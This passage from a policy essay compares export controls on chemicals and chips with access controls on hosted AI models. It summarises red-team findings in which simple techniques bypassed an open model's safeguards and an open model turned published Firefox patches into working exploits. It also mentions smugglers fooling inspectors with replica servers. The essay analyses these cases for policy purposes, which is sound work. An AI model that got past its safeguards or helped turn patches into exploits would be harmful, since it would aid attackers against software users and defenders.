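The Florida company would have struggled to pass the EU's test for professional users, because a property business has little obvious need for hundreds of AI chips. The New York case, which involved a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, is more worrying for anyone who relies on inspections, because prosecutors allege that the group displayed replica servers to fool people checking on the real ones. An inspector who only counts servers can therefore wrongly confirm that a buyer has kept its promise. Serial number checks, or chips that report their own location,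 would be harder to fool.

The cases do not show what share of smuggling the authorities catch. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the Texas company's $160 million would have bought about 5,300 chips, or roughly 4% of CNAS's median estimate of chips smuggled in one year. The New York case is several times larger. More prosecutions could mean better enforcement or more smuggling. Investigations also take so long that most of the charges concern chips that had already left the country.

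Quantity limits for chips have barely been tested. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced national caps on chip exports to much of the world, exempting orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips per buyer each year. A smuggler could have tried to split a large purchase among several companies, so the limit's effectiveness would have depended on how well officials linked buyers with the same owner. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

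In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export some powerful chips to China and began to review applications case by case. The new policy capped shipments of a chip to China at half the volume sold in the United States, and required independent testing and checks on the buyer's security. If smuggling has fallen since then, this may be because Chinese companies can buy some of the chips lawfully.

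### Customer checks for rented chips

A company that cannot buy restricted chips may be able to rent time on them in another country. The chips stay where the exporter promised they would, so inspectors checking their end use would find nothing wrong. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the American government close this gap by making companies that rent out large amounts of computing power verify their customers.

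The checks would apply above a threshold of computing power, set to catch the development of the most advanced models while leaving most customers alone. Officials would adjust the threshold over time. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would build the expertise to run the scheme with the industry, and would encourage other countries to adopt similar rules.

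Egan and Heim think controls on computing providers have an advantage over controls on chips, because a provider can limit how much computing a customer uses and suspend access at any time. An exporter can't do this with a chip it has shipped. The provider also has a continuing record of the customer's use, so it doesn't need to inspect a site. Customers could still hide behind shell companies or divide their work among providers, and a provider abroad could ignore an American rule unless it depended on American chips.

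The US Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's scheme because its identity check had no computing threshold, but narrower because it left out American customers.

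The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting requirement in January 2025. An order Trump had signed in 2021 still allowed the department to require identity checks. In May 2025, BIS instead published guidance on warning signs, such as a customer that will not say where its headquarters are. It also warned that providers could need a licence if they knew that a customer would train AI models for certain Chinese military or weapons purposes. The guidance gives careful companies a reason to question customers, but this is much less than a general duty to verify them, and without a working scheme there are no results to evaluate.

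### Why the evidence favours detection

Investigators can trace the events that support the claim that controls help detect attackers. In the Aldawsari case, a freight company telephoned the police, the police and the FBI followed up, and a jury convicted him. The evidence that controls prevent attacks is mostly the lower availability of controlled materials and the opinions of officials and businesses, and the best-known long bombing campaign continued despite controls.

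Some of this difference arises because an arrest produces documents, while a person who gives up after failing to find a chemical leaves no trace. Restrictions could therefore have prevented attacks that will never appear in any evaluation. They may also have contributed to detection, because someone who asks for the strong version of a product stands out if ordinary customers have switched to weaker ones. Some EU countries told the European Commission that licensing had made suspicious attempts easier to spot.

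Detection is more useful the sooner it happens. The Commission noted that terrorists could now prepare an attack in as little as two weeks, so a shop that reports a sale within a day may still give the police time to act. Chip investigations usually take much longer, and a smuggled chip can keep running in a data centre for years after the smuggler's conviction.

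## How AI access differs from a controlled chemical

Someone who gets an answer from an AI model can keep it, reuse it and send it to many other people, whereas a smuggled chemical is gone once it is used and a smuggled chip can be in only one data centre at a time. The table compares AI models with controlled chemicals on this and five other properties.

| Property | Controlled chemical | AI model | Effect on controls |
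|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Using it uses it up | People can copy answers, and any published weights, freely | Weaker |
| Seller | Every lawful purchase has one | A downloaded model has none | Weaker |
| Substitutes | Buyers often need a new supplier or method | A weaker model may do for part of a task | Weaker |
| View of use | The seller rarely sees what happens after delivery | The host sees every request | Stronger |
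| Withdrawal | The seller can refuse only the next order | The host can end access at once | Stronger |
| Number of sellers | Often thousands of shops | A few companies offer the most capable models | Stronger |

The three advantages apply only to hosted models, so the protection they give depends on how long attackers must wait to download a comparable model.

### Copies, downloads and weaker models

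If one customer gets dangerous advice past the monitors, closing the account prevents further questions but can't take back the advice, which the customer can share with anyone else.

Copying matters less when the attacker needs work done rather than information. An agent that breaks into a network has to read what it finds there and choose its next step, so an attacker with 100 targets needs roughly 100 runs, which a ban would interrupt. In this respect, hacking through a hosted model is more like hiring someone than buying a chemical, although the attacker can keep any tools the agent has written.

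A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* stresses that this loss is permanent. Ansari found that 15 of 20 ways to govern models in use rely on technology that a major provider already runs commercially, but they depend on the host's cooperation.

Companies that host the largest open models could still act as sellers, but they may not check what their customers are doing. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu), attack Firefox in an offline test. The researchers described the work as a security exercise but otherwise acted as real attackers would, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

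An attacker may not need the best model for every step, or at all. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that, without using Mythos, researchers can already find many of the flaws it finds. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) found that a weaker open model could add to what a stronger one achieved, because it approached problems differently.

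Low prices make it practical for an attacker to divide work among several AI models. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens of simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could use the cheapest model for routine steps and a hosted model for the hardest ones. When governments controlled one material, drug producers also switched to others, but they had to find new suppliers and learn new chemistry. An attacker may only need to change a software setting to switch models.

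### What a host can do that a chemical supplier cannot

A company that hosts an AI model can stop serving a customer in the middle of a task. It can also fix a weak safeguard for all its customers at once, whereas a chemical manufacturer can't change the peroxide it has already sold.

Tests suggest that hosted safeguards are harder to get past than those on open models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques that bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published this for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and more skilled attackers might have done better against Claude. But AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models.

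The most capable models also have few sellers. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, counted four substantive providers of closed hosted models and a far more crowded field of open ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that the four highest-scoring models on a general index in September were closed and the next four were open. Closing two American companies in 1995 disrupted the methamphetamine trade because so much of its supply came through them. A new AI capability starts out in a similar market, where a few companies can refuse a customer, but an attacker no longer needs them once open models catch up.

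### How far open-weight models trail

Most estimates from 2026 put leading open-weight models two to seven months behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and the day the open model's weights came out. Epoch AI averaged the gap on its own index of general ability.

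AISI tested hacking with 70 short tasks and with attacks on simulated networks, including the 32-step attack it had used to test Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cyber ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, covers both general ability and hacking.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability tested | How far behind |
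|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days when its weights came out |
| Epoch AI | The best available since January 2026 | General | Four months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General and hacking | About six months in general, four in hacking |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Four months on short tasks, nearly seven on long attacks |
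| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Six to seven months |

The gap in hacking seems to have narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But the measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident, so public scores may make open models look closer than they are.

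Raschka's method also leaves out any period when a company shares a model only with selected customers, although that period is the most useful to defenders. Members of Project Glasswing got Mythos Preview in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and by September Fasano and colleagues counted it among the similarly capable models that attackers could use. The defenders' head start therefore lasted four or five months.

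Z.ai provided a shorter head start, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and giving selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be enough to find a serious flaw, but it is rarely enough to fix it and get the fix to everyone who needs it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still change what the model learns beforehand. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the model's growing hacking ability to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

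It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, allowing three attempts at each. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removals therefore reduced the increase from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, or by about a sixth.

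The removals doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but this would make little difference to an attacker who could choose among targets. If attempts on two such flaws were independent, the released model would succeed on at least one 96% of the time, compared with 99% for the version without the removals.

Removing more of Kimi's hacking ability would probably damage skills that customers want, because exploiting a flaw and repairing it both require a good understanding of code. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Attackers could also use DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which by Moonshot's own count solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks, more than the released Kimi.

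According to Maier, Moonshot did not want open models to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and it thought such capabilities should spread gradually. It places Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The removals may have been enough to meet Moonshot's aim, but that aim is more modest than keeping hacking ability from attackers, who would still get it eventually.

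### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that trying indefinitely to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading would be ineffective and damaging to freedom. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A government can track the most advanced AI by watching the few largest computing clusters, but to stop anyone from getting a model that helps novices attack the power grid, it would have to watch more and smaller computers every year.

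Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by monitoring large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to monitor anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. A quantity threshold on AI use has the same problem because the smallest harmful amount keeps falling, whereas for a given chemical and use, that amount changes slowly, if at all.

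Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and wants society to use it to build defences. She supports limited delays, such as keeping the most advanced models private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting people start earlier. She does not promise that this will be enough, because AI might advance too fast, or somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already released much better at hacking.

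Access controls on hosted models mainly help by keeping attackers from using the leading model during the buffer, the time before open models catch up. If attackers can rent that model on the day it comes out, defenders have no head start, however long the buffer is. The controls do little to lengthen the buffer, except perhaps by making it harder for other companies to train on a model's answers.

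### What has to happen during a delay

Despite Toner's criticism, a temporary restriction can still be worthwhile if people use the time to build defences. Suppose a defence takes *D* months to build and attackers get an open model after *L* months. If work on the defence starts immediately, people are exposed for *D* − *L* months, or not at all if *D* is no larger than *L*. If nobody starts until the open model appears, people are exposed for all *D* months, and the restriction has only postponed the harm.

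The building times in this table are invented, but they show how differently the same delay can work.

| Defence | Time to build | Exposure after a 5-month delay | Exposure after a 10-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a browser and updating its users | 1 month | None | None |
| Replacing a hospital's outdated equipment | 24 months | 19 months | 14 months |
| Developing and producing a new vaccine | 60 months | 55 months | 50 months |

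Doubling the delay reduces the hospital's exposure by about a quarter, but it reduces the exposure of people waiting for the vaccine by less than a tenth.

To protect software, defenders need to get access to the restricted model, find the flaws, write and test repairs, and get the repairs onto users' machines. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing helped defenders find more than 10,000 flaws. Fixing them seems to have been harder than finding them, since few of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed by November.

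A published repair can help attackers before users install it, because it shows where the flaw is. In tests by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 used published repairs to compromise all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including preparation. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed. Both browsers now get weekly updates, which the researchers think may be too slow. They recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship.

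A delay of five months is long enough for a browser company to change how it releases updates. Hospitals and water companies need more help, because many of them cannot update old equipment quickly. During the delay, somebody would have to list the systems that cannot be repaired in time, disconnect them from the internet where possible, and practise running without them. Toner also suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. A company that restricts a model could report how many users have received fixes for the flaws the model found, and widen access as that number rises.

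Biological defences take longer to put in place than software fixes. Toner, who stresses that she is not an expert in the field, suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Governments could buy protective equipment within months, but new vaccines usually take years of research and trials, and manufacturers cannot deliver them to everybody overnight, as software companies can with an update.

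Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun. OpenAI had said in its safety documentation for Deep Research, a tool launched in February 2025, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Nearly two years later, a few more months of restricted access would add little unless governments used them to finish defences already under way.

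Longer restrictions are therefore easier to justify in biology than in hacking, and publishing a dangerous model's weights needs more caution because nobody can reverse it. How much time remains is uncertain, since AISI warns that its estimates cover only hacking. Screening DNA orders works whichever model the customer used. The DNA's seller can still ask questions and refuse the order, so controls on materials can cover some of what controls on AI miss.

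### Who decides who gets access

Restrictions that last for years give the companies that run them a lot of power. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to this arrangement, arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced tools for cyber defence and that control should not be left to a few companies with closed models. Mozilla compares the situation to one company's attempt to own "the front door to the web". It points to a New Zealand broadcaster that has built speech models for the Māori language, and to East African farmers who diagnose crop disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

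A narrow restriction on advanced hacking models would not affect the farmers, but it could affect a small security team whose work depends on a provider's permission. AISI is concerned about misuse of open models but says they also benefit users, who can keep their data to themselves and rely on a version that no provider can alter or withdraw. Foreign defenders had good reason to want that independence when the Trump administration barred non-US nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026. The power to withdraw a model immediately helps to stop attackers, but it also makes honest customers vulnerable to decisions they cannot influence.

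Supporters of access controls reply that, in practice, publishing a model helps attackers sooner than defenders. An attacker can use it immediately, while a hospital with hardly any security staff may take years to benefit. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious users could do, though they acknowledged that the model could also help defenders. Restricting access can at least give defenders a head start, but this mostly benefits those who can pass the vetting, many of which are large organisations.

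Both sides have a stake in the debate. Anthropic earns money from closed models, Z.ai competes by publishing its own, and Mozilla has long promoted open software. The objection about power is strongest against permanent restrictions and vague criteria, such as OpenAI's rule limiting its highest tier to "trusted customer partners". It is much weaker against a restriction that covers one capability for a few months, with published criteria and a way to appeal.

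Such a restriction could also end when open models match the capability it covers. After that, it would mainly hinder defenders who follow the rules, although a hosted model may still be easier and cheaper to use than a downloaded one. A government could try to prevent this by banning the release of powerful open models, but it would also need to stop foreign developers and people who already had copies. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.
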